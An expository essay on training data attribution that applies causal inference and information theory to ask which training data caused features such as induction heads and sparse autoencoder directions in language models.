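# Identifying which training data shaped a model's internal representations

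## What does it mean for training data to cause a representation?

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm works through a large body of text, the corpus, and after each batch changes the weights slightly so that the network predicts the text better. Nobody designs the resulting internal structure, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks carry out their computations, have found parts of it that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic, a kind of programming error or a rule for copying repeated text. Research on training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a property of the trained model. The question of which data gave rise to a given internal structure, and what evidence could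 settle it, belongs to both fields.

Suppose a researcher finds a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a model. The feature is a quantity, computed partway through the network, that is high on sentences about the bridge, lower on sentences about other San Francisco landmarks and near zero on most other text. The training corpus contains forty thousand pages that mention the bridge. In some sense, those pages probably produced the feature. But they include travel guides, engineering histories and several hundred copies of one encyclopedia article, and the copies alone might have been enough. A model trained without any pages about the bridge might have formed much the same feature from pages about the city's other sights. A second training run on the same pages, with a different random seed, might not have produced a separate feature for the bridge at all.

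### Training as a function

It helps to write training as a function,

W = T(D, A, s),

where D is the corpus, A the architecture together with the rest of the training recipe, and s the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Given all three, and hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly, the weights W follow. A representation is then a measurement on the trained model, R = φ(W), and φ is the probe function. For the bridge feature, φ(W) might be the feature's average activation on a hundred fixed test sentences about the bridge, minus its average on a hundred sentences about something else. The test sentences belong to φ and stay the same whatever corpus the model learned from.

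The formula includes the seed because randomness in training can change what a model learns from the same data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes forked-run experiments, in which researchers start several continuations from one saved, partly trained model and vary a single factor. When only the random noise of the training algorithm differs, forks made early may reach quite different solutions, while forks made later tend to reach solutions connected by a straight line through parameter space along which error stays similarly low. The survey also cites work in which representations and the time of their appearance were largely consistent across seeds. So the seed may matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the representation. The order of the data is also part of the cause, since degrading the data early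 in training can leave permanent deficits that the same degradation later does not.

### Two kinds of representation

Induction heads are the simpler of the two kinds of representation that much of the evidence relies on. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, contains attention heads, which let the computation at one token (a word or piece of a word) draw on earlier tokens. In the sequence A B C A B, an induction head at the second B attends mostly to the C that followed the first B, which raises the predicted probability of another C. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the mechanism in two steps. A head in one layer copies some information about the previous token into each token. A head in a later layer then uses that information to find where the current token occurred before and retrieves what came next. Ordinary attention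 heads learn to do this during standard training, without being designed for it.

The presence of an induction head can be measured. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses an induction score. The researchers feed the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and, for each token in the repeat, record how much attention a head places on the token that came next in the original. A head with an average of 0.8 puts 80% of its attention where the copying rule requires. Because the sequence is random, phrases memorized from the corpus are of little help.

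Sparse autoencoder features take more machinery. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, separate network on the activations of the first, that is, on the intermediate numbers it computes from an input. The second network learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂, … and approximates each activation vector h as a weighted sum

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

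under a constraint or penalty that keeps most of the coefficients z at zero. Each direction is a feature, and its coefficient is how active the feature is on that input. The bridge feature would be one such direction.

The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its random seed, which complicates any comparison between models. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features recurred across seeds at the sparsity setting k = 64, about 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256, all with one billion training tokens, the most tried. Barez and colleagues report that the share is often below half, and that frequent and semantically clear features are more stable. So if a researcher retrains the model without the bridge pages, fits a new autoencoder and finds no bridge feature, the change of autoencoder may be the cause, rather than the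 removal of the pages. Holding the direction fixed, or checking several autoencoders for each model, helps separate the two effects.

### The current input and the past corpus

A feature's activation depends both on the text the model is processing and on the model's weights, which depend on the text it processed during training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes networks as learning parameters that implement algorithms, which then take data as input and transform activations step by step. In the notation above, the activation is a(x, W). Changing the input x while holding W fixed is an experiment on a finished model, whereas changing the training data D means producing another W.

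*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attribution to input features, to training data and to the model's own components. It argues that the three largely share the same techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation) and differ in what one varies. This makes their results easy to confuse. If the bridge feature fires on a Chinese sentence about the bridge, that is a fact about a(x, W), and the corpus might still have contained almost no Chinese text about the bridge. Similarly, if forcing the feature to a high value makes the model's answers drift towards bridges, that is good evidence that the representation affects the output, but it has no bearing on where the representation came from.

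A model acquires induction heads through training, but the tokens these heads copy come from the current input. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes the heads as performing induction "over the context, rather than over the training data". The copied tokens may never have appeared next to each other in the training corpus.

### Observing and intervening

To observe a variable is to record the value it happens to have. To intervene is to set it from outside. The causal effect of the bridge pages on the feature, for a given architecture and seed, is a difference between two training runs:

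effect = φ(T(D, A, s)) − φ(T(D′, A, s)),

where D′ is the corpus without those pages. If the feature scores 0.62 in the actual model and 0.15 in the other, the effect is 0.47, and the remaining 0.15 needs some other source, perhaps the pages about the rest of the city. The second run is the counterfactual: what would have happened under a corpus that nobody used. (The definition also needs a decision about what, if anything, fills the space of the deleted pages, and about how to combine different seeds.)

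In principle, researchers can retrain a model on different data while keeping everything else the same, whereas doctors cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. Barez and colleagues say that controlled manipulation of the training data would give the strongest evidence, but that researchers seldom attempt it at realistic scale because of the cost. Instead, they mostly have to work with existing models, each with its own corpus, size and history.

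Comparing such models can make training data appear to cause a feature when it doesn't. Imagine 200 models from different laboratories, half with large budgets and half with small ones. Large-budget laboratories tend to license a certain collection of travel writing, while the others tend not to. Suppose the bridge feature forms in 90% of large-budget models and 10% of small-budget models, and that the travel collection makes no difference. The counts of models with the feature are as follows.

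| | Collection included | Collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| Large budget | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Small budget | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All models | 74 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

The bottom row shows a gap of 48 percentage points, which vanishes within each budget class. The budget is a common cause of the corpus and the feature, so the two are dependent even though neither affects the other.

If a coin flip instead decides whether each laboratory includes the collection, on average 50 large-budget and 50 small-budget models receive it, and the same numbers do not. The feature then appears in about 45 + 5 = 50 of the 100 models in each group, so the spurious gap disappears. Randomisation works because only the coin flip determines who gets the collection, and nothing about a laboratory affects the flip. The flip doesn't depend on budget or on common causes that nobody thought to record, whose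 effects sorting by budget class could not remove. Chance imbalances remain in a small sample and shrink as it grows.

The same example gives identifiability its meaning. A quantity is identifiable if the available data, together with the stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. Suppose the records omit the budgets. The bottom row is then compatible with the story just told, in which the collection has no effect, and equally with a story in which the collection raises the chance of the feature from 26% to 74% and money has nothing to do with it. Two hundred thousand models with the same proportions would leave the two stories exactly as well supported as two hundred do. To choose between them one needs something different in kind: the budgets, plus the assumption that no further common cause is at work, or else the coin, under which one story predicts 50 against 50 and the other 74 against 26.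 (Writers on sparse autoencoders also speak of identifiability, meaning whether training recovers the true underlying directions, if there are any. The definition is the same, but the unknown quantity is another one.)

In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the models became sharply better at using earlier context in the same window. This timing suggests that the heads caused the improvement, but some third change might have driven both. Deleting the heads from a finished model shows only that the finished model depends on them. So, as Barez and colleagues recount, the researchers intervened on the heads' formation with an architectural change called a "smeared key", which builds the copying of previous-token information into the attention computation. One-layer models then acquired an ability they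 otherwise never develop, and the transition came earlier in deeper models. This is fairly strong evidence that forming the circuit causes the ability. But the experiment varied A, so it doesn't show what in D makes the heads form.

### Direction, examples and properties

"Did this text produce that feature?" runs together three questions, and evidence for an answer to one often passes for an answer to all.

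One question is whether the text influenced the feature or the feature influenced the text. A symmetric measure of dependence, such as mutual information (the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another), has the same value either way. For a fixed corpus, timing usually settles the question, because the pages were written before training began and the model could not have influenced them. The case is different when a model helps write its own training data. But timing doesn't show which pages shaped the feature, because every page in the corpus came before it.

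It is harder to tell which of several correlated examples caused a feature. Travel guides and encyclopedia articles about the bridge tend to occur in the same corpora. If they always do, the records contain only models with both and models with neither, and a total effect of 0.47 could come entirely from either source or be split between them in any proportion. Separating their effects requires corpora that contain one without the other. Even then, the examples may interact. Suppose a feature forms whenever at least one copy of a certain article is present, and a corpus has two copies. The feature disappears only if both are removed, so testing each copy singly gives an effect of zero, which is misleading about the pair. Zhang and colleagues criticise leave-one-out retraining, which trains the model again without one example and measures the difference, for overlooking such interactions between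 data points. Interactions can also work in the opposite direction from what one would expect. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Borkar and colleagues in which deleting some personal information from the training data could increase a model's memorisation of the personal information that remained.

Suppose that randomly including or excluding pages across many training runs has shown that the encyclopedia copies matter. We still don't know which of their properties matters. It could be their subject, the number of repetitions, their plain style, or how regularly "San Francisco" follows "Golden Gate Bridge". The experiment can't separate these because it included or excluded whole pages. Separating them requires changing one property while keeping the others fixed, which is easiest with synthetic data. Chan and colleagues, in work that Barez and colleagues summarise, trained transformers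 on artificial sequences and found that learning from context emerged only when items came in bursts and the data had a long tail of rare classes. When the same content was spread out evenly, the models stored the information in their weights instead. The arrangement of the data caused this difference, so a search by subject would not have distinguished the two corpora.

The property of the training data that causes a representation may not even be visible to a reader. The survey also describes subliminal learning, in which a student model trained on a teacher model's output can inherit the teacher's hidden bias, even from data that seem unrelated to it, such as sequences of numbers. Someone trying to identify the responsible examples by their content would have had no reason to pick any of them.

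## Why can mutual information not tell cause from effect?

Mutual information measures how far two variables are from being independent. For a property D of the corpus and a property R of the trained model, it is

I(D; R) = Σ P(d, r) log₂ [ P(d, r) / (P(d) P(r)) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of values d and r. P(d, r) is how often the pair occurs, and P(d) P(r) is how often it would occur if the two variables were independent. Logarithms to base 2 give a result in bits. If D and R trade places, the factors in the denominator change order and the sum runs over the same pairs, so I(R; D) is the same number. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, accordingly define it as the information "of X on Y or vice versa".

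Mutual information also equals H(R) − H(R | D), where H(R), the entropy of R, is the average uncertainty about R in bits, and H(R | D) is the average uncertainty that remains once D is known. This difference is the amount by which knowing the corpus reduces uncertainty about the model. It always equals H(D) − H(D | R), the amount by which knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the corpus, so this form is symmetric even though it looks more directional.

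For a worked example, take a large collection of trained models. Let D be 1 if a model's corpus contains whole software repositories and 0 if it contains only single files. Let R be 1 if the model has a feature that is active when code refers to something defined in another file. Each variable is 1 half the time, and they agree with probability 0.8. The pairs (1, 1) and (0, 0) then have probability 0.4 each, and the two mixed pairs 0.1 each. Under independence every pair would have probability 0.25. So

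I(D; R) = 0.8 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits.

The probabilities used to calculate mutual information describe a population of models. A single trained model has only one corpus and one set of features, and one pair of values is not enough to calculate mutual information.

### Three causal structures with the same 0.278 bits

In the simplest structure, D causes R. Each laboratory tosses a coin to decide whether to collect whole repositories. Training on them produces the feature with probability 0.8, and training without them produces it with probability 0.2.

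In another, R causes D. Each record pairs a model with a corpus that the model helped to assemble. Half of the models happen to have the feature already, and the laboratory uses them to score candidate documents. Models with the feature give high scores to complete repositories, which therefore stay whole in 80% of cases. Models without it give them low scores, and only 20% of those corpora end up with whole repositories. (Models do influence training data in practice, though this story is invented.)

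In the remaining structure neither affects the other. Half of the laboratories set out to build coding assistants. Call this C = 1. Such laboratories usually collect whole repositories, and they also usually train with a long context window, the stretch of text that a model processes at once. The long window produces the feature, which would form just as well from long legal documents. Let D and R each copy C, with independent errors of probability ε. They agree if both copies are right or both are wrong, so

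(1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.8, which gives ε = (1 − √0.6) / 2 ≈ 0.113.

All three structures produce the same four probabilities, but they differ in what happens when somebody sets D from outside, written as do(D = 1) or do(D = 0) in the literature on causality.

| Structure | Observed: P(R=1 given D=1) − P(R=1 given D=0) | After intervention: P(R=1 given do(D=1)) − P(R=1 given do(D=0)) |
|---|---|---|
| D causes R | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
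| R causes D | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| C causes both | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

If a model's representation affected the training data because that model scored the documents, replacing the corpus afterward doesn't change the model. If the length of the context window affected both the data and the representation, adding repositories to the data doesn't change that length.

These structures can also occur together, which widens the range of possible answers. Suppose timing rules out any influence of R on D, but hidden common causes may exist alongside a real effect. Half of the models have D = 1, and 80% of those have the feature. For the other half, the share that would have had the feature if the corpus had included repositories is unknown, and could be anything from none to all. So P(R=1 given do(D=1)) lies between 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The same reasoning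 puts P(R=1 given do(D=0)) between 0.1 and 0.6. The causal effect of the repositories could therefore be anything from −0.2 to 0.8, and collecting more records of this kind would not narrow that range.

None of this depends on the variables being binary. For any pair of variables whose values come from independent draws of one fixed distribution, the joint distribution factorises both ways:

P(d, r) = P(d) P(r | d) = P(r) P(d | r).

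Either product can be used to generate the data, by drawing D first and then R by a rule that depends on D, or by drawing R first and then D by a rule that depends on R. In the example, the first rule could be to draw a random number N between 0 and 1 and set R = 1 if N is below 0.8 (when D = 1) or below 0.2 (when D = 0). An equally good rule generates D from R. In *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe it as well known that the direction cannot be found from such data. Finding it requires an assumption about how nature, or a training run, generates the variables.

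### Measuring an influence whose direction is known

Janzing and colleagues accept mutual information as a measure of causal strength in one case, once something else has established the direction of the influence. If the true causal graph is a single arrow from X to Y, with no common cause, the influence of X on Y generates all of the dependence, and they require the arrow's strength to equal I(X; Y). By this standard, the repositories have a causal strength of 0.278 bits in the structure where D causes R, and zero in the other two.

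When D and R have a common cause C, their mutual information includes the dependence that C created. Conditioning on C removes that dependence by measuring I(D; R | C), the information that D gives about R among cases with the same C. But Janzing and colleagues show that this measure can miss a real effect. Suppose laboratories collect whole repositories (D) if and only if they build coding assistants (C), and the repositories raise the probability of the feature (R) from 0.2 to 0.8. D never varies among laboratories with the same C, so I(D; R | C) is zero, even though setting D still changes the probability of R by 0.6.

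Their own measure starts from an intervention on the arrow. Imagine the arrow from X to Y as a wire. Cut it, and feed the loose end with values of X drawn at random from the overall distribution of X, regardless of everything else. The causal strength is the relative entropy between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut, that is, the average of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. When Y has one other cause Z, this comes to

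strength = Σ P(x, y, z) log₂ [ P(y | x, z) / Σₓ′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′) ].

Janzing and colleagues illustrate cutting the arrow with a vaccine that older people request more often and that works less well for them. Cutting the arrow there means handing out the same number of doses at random, ignoring age and intention. For the repositories, it means shuffling the corpora among the laboratories. Each model then has the feature with probability 0.5 whatever its laboratory's aims, and the measure is 0.278 bits, whereas conditional mutual information was zero.

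The calculation requires P(y | x, z) for combinations that never occur, here an assistant-building laboratory without repositories. Janzing and colleagues assume that these probabilities exist and point out that observational data cannot supply them, even to someone who knows the whole causal graph. In the records just described, either the repositories or the laboratories' aims could be responsible for the feature, and both explanations fit every row. Janzing and colleagues' definition also assumes that the causal graph is known and that there are no hidden common causes, so it defines the size of an influence but does not help discover one.

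The measure based on cutting the arrow corrects a weakness in the simple difference of 0.6, which averages over everything else. Suppose a feature forms when the corpus contains exactly one of two file formats, and a separate coin toss determines whether each format is included. Adding the first format creates the feature in half of the cases and removes it in the other half, so its average effect is zero. But when the second format is held fixed, the first fully determines whether the feature forms, and the measure gives 1 bit.

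### Additive noise

Several methods are claimed to recover causal direction from observational data. Each adds an assumption under which the process that generates the data is simpler or more stable in one direction than in the other.

An additive-noise model assumes that Y = f(X) + N, where X is the cause, Y is the effect and N is noise independent of X. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = 3X² + N, where N is independent of X and is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A model in the reverse direction would need X to be a function of Y plus noise independent of Y. But X is always 0 when Y is −1 or 1, and is −1 or 1 with equal probability when Y is 2 or 4. The variation left in X depends on Y, so no additive-noise model exists in the reverse direction, and an analyst who accepts the assumption can conclude that X is the cause.

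According to *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016), Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that the direction of a linear relation with non-Gaussian noise can be identified given enough data, and Hoyer and colleagues extended this to almost all nonlinear functions, even with Gaussian noise. The exceptions are mathematically rare. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) reports a proof by Zhang and Hyvärinen that, under mild conditions, they fall into five classes. The best known is a linear relation between Gaussian variables. If X has variance 1 and Y = 0.6X + N, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.64, then X = 0.6Y + N′ fits equally well, with noise of the same variance.

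The repository example is another exception. If the noise flips a binary value with probability 0.2, each of D and R can be described as the other with independent flips. So even an analyst certain that the noise is additive would learn nothing about causal direction from the 0.278 bits of mutual information.

In a richer case, D might be the number of relevant pages and R the strength of a feature. A training run would then satisfy the assumption only if the noise came mostly from the seed and had the same distribution at every D. That seems unlikely for features that form abruptly. The feature might form under no seed with ten pages and under every seed with a million. Somewhere in between, half of the seeds might produce it, so its strength would be close to 0 in some runs and close to 1 in others. The spread would therefore depend on D. Newer methods allow the spread to vary by using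 the form Y = f(X) + g(X) × N, in which the cause also scales the noise. Scaling can widen or narrow a distribution, but it cannot turn one with a single peak into one with two.

The additive-noise assumption suits measurement error better. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* calls it natural when variation comes from measuring an otherwise deterministic relation. If researchers estimate a feature's strength from a small sample of test sentences, part of the error may well be additive. But even when the data come from an identifiable additive-noise model, *Causal Discovery with Score Matching on Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise* (2023) proves that a method which wrongly assumes Gaussian noise is not guaranteed to find the right causal direction.

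### Compression

Tests based on compression compare the lengths of two descriptions. One gives the distribution of X and then the rule for getting Y from X, and the other does the reverse. The test picks the direction with the shorter description. In the example above, the description from X to Y consists of three equally likely values, one formula and a coin toss. In the reverse direction, Y has four values with probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, and getting X from Y takes separate rules for small and large Y.

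The justification is a postulate by Janzing and Schölkopf, that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism which turns it into an effect contain no information about each other. The length of a description here means its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If X causes Y and the postulate holds, then, up to a constant,

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)).

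No algorithm can compute K in general, so practical tests use approximations. In *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025) fit a small Bayesian neural network in each direction and add the number of bits needed to describe the network to the number needed to encode its errors. They tested the method on twelve synthetic benchmarks and on the Tübingen pairs, a collection of real variables with known causal direction. It identified every direction correctly in the five simpler synthetic sets and had the highest accuracy of the compared methods on the Tübingen pairs. So the postulate has some empirical support in ordinary scientific data.

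Tran and colleagues also state that the method assumes no hidden common cause, so that if X and Y are dependent, one must cause the other. If C causes both D and R, such a test cannot return the correct answer, "neither". The method still did well on synthetic pairs with a hidden common cause, but in each of those pairs one variable also caused the other. Tran and colleagues warn of a bias towards whichever variable looks more Gaussian, because they encode the cause using a Gaussian distribution. For the binary repository variables, the two descriptions are equally long, so the test would end in a tie.

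Training fits the postulate that cause and mechanism are independent in some settings. If a laboratory trains on an unfiltered web crawl, the people who wrote the pages knew nothing about the optimiser, so the corpus should carry little information about how the network learns. But laboratories that choose their data mixture by running small trials, and then tune the learning rate to suit it, deliberately fit the data and the training process to each other. The more carefully they do this, the weaker the reason to expect that the shorter description will be the one that runs from cause to effect.

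### Several environments

The impossibility result applies to independent draws from one fixed distribution. But records of trained models often come in groups, such as several models from each laboratory, and the distribution changes from one group to the next. Within a group, the records may be exchangeable, meaning that their order is irrelevant.

Suppose D causes R by the same mechanism everywhere. Half of the corpora in laboratory A contain whole repositories, and 90% of those in laboratory B do.

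| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| P(D=1) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| P(R=1 given D=1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P(R=1 given D=0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P(R=1) | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| P(D=1 given R=1) | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| P(D=1 given R=0) | 0.20 | 0.69 |

If D causes R, only the share of corpora with repositories has changed. If R causes D, both the frequency of the feature and the rule that turns the feature into a corpus have changed, by amounts that fit together exactly. That coincidence is implausible if causes and mechanisms vary independently.

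Reizinger and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. They describe the distribution of the cause by one hidden parameter and the mechanism by another, and assume that the two are statistically independent. Guo and colleagues had already shown that the causal direction is identifiable when both parameters vary across environments. Reizinger and colleagues prove that variation in only one is enough, provided the data contain no independences that the causal graph does not imply. They confirmed the result in experiments on synthetic data.

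Both candidate structures in the theorem have an arrow between the variables, and neither has a common cause. If a common cause C produces both D and R, and C = 1 in 90% of a laboratory's projects instead of 50%, then P(R=1 given D=1) rises from 0.80 to about 0.88 and P(R=1 given D=0) from 0.20 to about 0.53. By symmetry, the conditional probabilities of D given R change in the same way. An analyst who saw the probabilities change in both directions would at least have reason to suspect that something is missing, but a similar pattern could appear if a cause and a mechanism changed together.

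Training data and other design choices probably do change together between laboratories. A laboratory that buys a different corpus tends to have a different architecture, tokenizer and training budget as well, chosen by the same people for the same reasons. The independence assumption is much more credible when one laboratory trains a family of models by a fixed recipe and changes only the data mixture, which comes close to an experiment. Reizinger and colleagues relate their theorem to the known result that, without common causes, intervening on single variables is enough to identify causal structure.

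### Following the model through training

Training takes time, and laboratories often save checkpoints, copies of the weights at successive stages. A researcher could record a property X of the data in each stretch of training and the strength Y of a feature at each checkpoint, and ask whether past data help to predict the feature. Transfer entropy is a measure of this kind:

T(X → Y) = I(Y now; past of X | past of Y).

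Transfer entropy, T(X → Y), is the information that the past of X gives about the present of Y beyond what the past of Y already gives. Unlike mutual information, it has a direction, since T(X → Y) and T(Y → X) can differ. Directed information is roughly the sum of these terms over all time steps. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (2009) explains that directed information can also include dependence within the same time step, which transfer entropy omits.

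The arrow in the notation stands for prediction. A laboratory might switch to code halfway through training and lower the learning rate at the same moment. If the lower rate is what allows the feature to form, the switch to code still predicts the feature. *Reverse-engineering biological networks from large data sets* (2017) warns that information transfer does not imply a causal interaction. It also notes that directed information was first used to calculate achievable rates on a known communication channel with feedback, where the engineer already knows how the parts are connected.

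Even without hidden causes, transfer entropy can assign influence to the wrong source. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) gives an example with two binary series. X is a fresh coin toss at every step, and Y is 1 exactly when the previous values of X and Y differed. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, which is all of the uncertainty about Y. But neither the past of X nor the past of Y gives any information about Y on its own. Given the past of X, the past of Y also adds 1 bit. The information comes from the two pasts combined, and the formula assigns it to whichever series the analyst adds last.

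If two separate series of coin tosses, X and Y, instead determine a third series in this way, the transfer entropy from each to the third is zero, although together they determine it completely. James and colleagues trace both errors to conditioning. Conditioning on a variable removes the information it shares with the other variable and adds the information that only the two together provide.

In training, the change in the weights at each step depends on both the batch of data and the current weights. A batch of code may strengthen a feature that has already begun to form but do nothing in a network where it hasn't. Transfer entropy can also fail to detect an influence. Janzing and colleagues discuss two series that copy each other at every step. Each series' own past then predicts its present perfectly, so the transfer entropy is zero in both directions, even though the two series influence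 each other as strongly as possible.

A single training run adds two difficulties. If the laboratory fixes the order of the data in advance, X has no uncertainty, and its transfer entropy to anything is zero. Researchers who estimate the probabilities from one run must also assume that the relation between data and feature stays the same at every step. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory* notes that transfer entropy implicitly assumes this kind of stationarity. Training violates this assumption because the learning rate changes and some features form only once, over a short period.

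Suppose instead that a researcher runs training many times and draws each batch at random, independently of everything that came before. The draw then works like the coin flip for the travel collection, and any dependence between the batch and the next change in the feature is an effect of the batch. The randomisation justifies this causal conclusion, and transfer entropy only summarises it. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) describes a more general alternative, Ay and Polani's information flow, which is defined with probabilities under intervention. It replaces observed values with imposed ones, so calculating it requires either experiments or a causal graph from which to derive the experiments' results.

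### What is a representation about?

Philosophers have encountered the same symmetry when asking what makes one thing a representation of another. A map of a city has high mutual information with the city, and that quantity is the same in both directions, even though the map represents the city and not the reverse.

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it means physically for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system, and shows a problem with using mutual information as the answer. In his example, a computer with a camera inside a shipping container is programmed to find an object and store its position. Over many searches with the object in different places, the mutual information between the computer's memory and the object's position grows, whatever format the computer stores it in. But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's metal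 case, where it displaces electrons and breaks chemical bonds. In enough microscopic detail, the case may contain as much information about the object as the memory does, yet nobody would say that the case knows where the object is.

Flint adds an example in which knowledge grows but mutual information does not. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor is learning something. But its mutual information with itself always equals its entropy, and the drawing doesn't increase it. He concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but must also be accessible and useful. One can reply that the trace in the metal case no longer shows up under coarser measurement, while the record in memory does. But then the amount of knowledge depends on how one chooses to describe the system. Trained weights raise a similar problem, since a model may contain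 information about a document without using that information in any computation.

Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment theory, explains the asymmetry by optimisation. A map is about a city because somebody adjusted the map to fit the city. If somebody instead rebuilt the city to fit the map, the map would be a plan. Which one was adjusted is a fact about their history, and the finished pair may look the same either way. This is a version of teleosemantics, the theory that a symbol means what something has selected or designed it to reflect. A rival theory, that a map is about whatever it fits best, has trouble with a blindfolded person who is in Paris, believes she is in London and has a detailed but entirely wrong idea of her surroundings. Her beliefs are still about the place where she is, although they fit it badly.

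Mann (2023), in *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, agrees that mutual information "implies nothing about causality", but he rightly objects to philosophers who conclude from this that information theory is irrelevant to content. Mutual information also cannot distinguish signals from cues, because it applies to both. The honeybee's waggle dance is a signal, because natural selection shaped both the dance and the response to it. The position of the sun is a cue, because bees use it for navigation although nothing shaped the sun for that purpose.

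Communication theory, the engineering discipline that Claude Shannon founded, contains more than this one measure. Its standard model has a sender that encodes messages and a receiver that decodes them, and several of its main theorems make sense only for signals. The noisy-channel theorem, for example, concerns how accurately a receiver can reconstruct a message when the sender is free to design the code around the noise. No one can redesign the sun in this way. Mann contrasts this with a theorem by Kelly, which takes the mutual information as fixed and asks how much a receiver can gain from it, and which therefore holds for cues as well. In the standard model the code determines the content. If a sender transmits heads as 1 and tails as 0, then 101 means heads, tails, heads, because the designer built sender and receiver to work together under that code. The causal link that mutual information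 lacks is part of the model from the start. (Mann acknowledges that some philosophers do define content through correlation. He assumes that cues have none.)

Applied to a neural network, Mann's account suggests that the pages that caused a feature to form are part of its history but need not be what it is about. A researcher tracing training data might want a different answer. Training adjusts the earlier and later layers together, so they are somewhat like a sender and a receiver built for each other. When the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active, the later layers use it to predict text about the bridge. If that signal has content, it concerns the text now in front of the model.

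Optimisation history supplies the causal direction that mutual information lacks. The training algorithm changes the weights to fit a fixed corpus, but does not change the text. This is a causal claim because it implies that a different corpus would have led to different changes in the weights. It relies on knowledge of the training procedure, which cannot be inferred from the joint distribution of D and R.

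The training history is much less informative about any single feature. Training adjusts all the weights together to minimise one quantity, the error in predicting text. No step adjusts the bridge feature separately to make it reflect bridges. The feature may have formed because it improves predictions about the bridge, or as a side effect of weight changes that improve other predictions. To claim that training selected it for the bridge, we would need to show that its usefulness on text about the bridge helped it form.

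Like timing, the training history doesn't show which particular pages shaped the feature. The algorithm adjusted the weights to fit the pages about the bridge, but in the same sense it also adjusted them to fit millions of pages about tax law. Only some of those pages would have changed the feature if they had been removed from the training data.

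## How much do trained weights reveal about a single example?

The repository example paired one property of the corpus with one property of the model. We can also compare the whole dataset D with all of the weights W by using their mutual information, I(W; D). For an actual training run, this quantity tends to have the same value whatever the network has learned, even though it seems like a natural measure of what training has stored.

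Suppose a laboratory picks one of eight datasets at random and keeps the training recipe and seed fixed, so that each dataset produces exactly one set of weights. If no two sets are identical, even if they differ only in the ninth decimal place of a single weight, the weights identify the dataset, and the mutual information between weights and dataset, I(W; D), is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It is 3 bits whether the network can reproduce its dataset or its behaviour hardly depends on the data.

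If the data are continuous, the mutual information I(W; D) between the trained weights W and the training data D can be infinite. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, point out that even one data point from a continuous distribution contains infinite information, and that a procedure that only outputs the average of its data can have unbounded mutual information with them. This is a practical problem in learning theory. A known theorem says that the average gap between a model's error on its n training examples and its error on new ones is at most √(2 I(W; D) / n), for losses between 0 and 1 and information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and this limit is useless when I(W; D) is infinite. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) describes such limits as infinite or trivial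 for deterministic training, and measures the information in the model's predictions instead.

### Information up to a tolerance

It is a mistake to treat every digit of every weight as significant. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) start from the observation that one can disturb many weights without changing the network's performance. A weight that can take any value contains no information about the task, and the amount of information increases with how precisely the weight must be set.

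To turn this into a number, one chooses a distribution P over the weights before seeing the dataset, and a distribution Q around the trained weights afterwards. The best Q minimises

(average training loss under Q) + β × KL(Q ‖ P),

where KL is the relative entropy from the last section. The information in the weights is the value of KL(Q ‖ P) at that minimum. A wide Q is cheap to describe but damages the loss, and β sets the price of one against the other.

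For a single weight, suppose P is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training ends with the weight at 0. If the loss is so sensitive to the weight that Q can have a standard deviation of only 0.01, the weight contains about 5.9 bits of information. If Q can have a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight contains about 0.5 bits.

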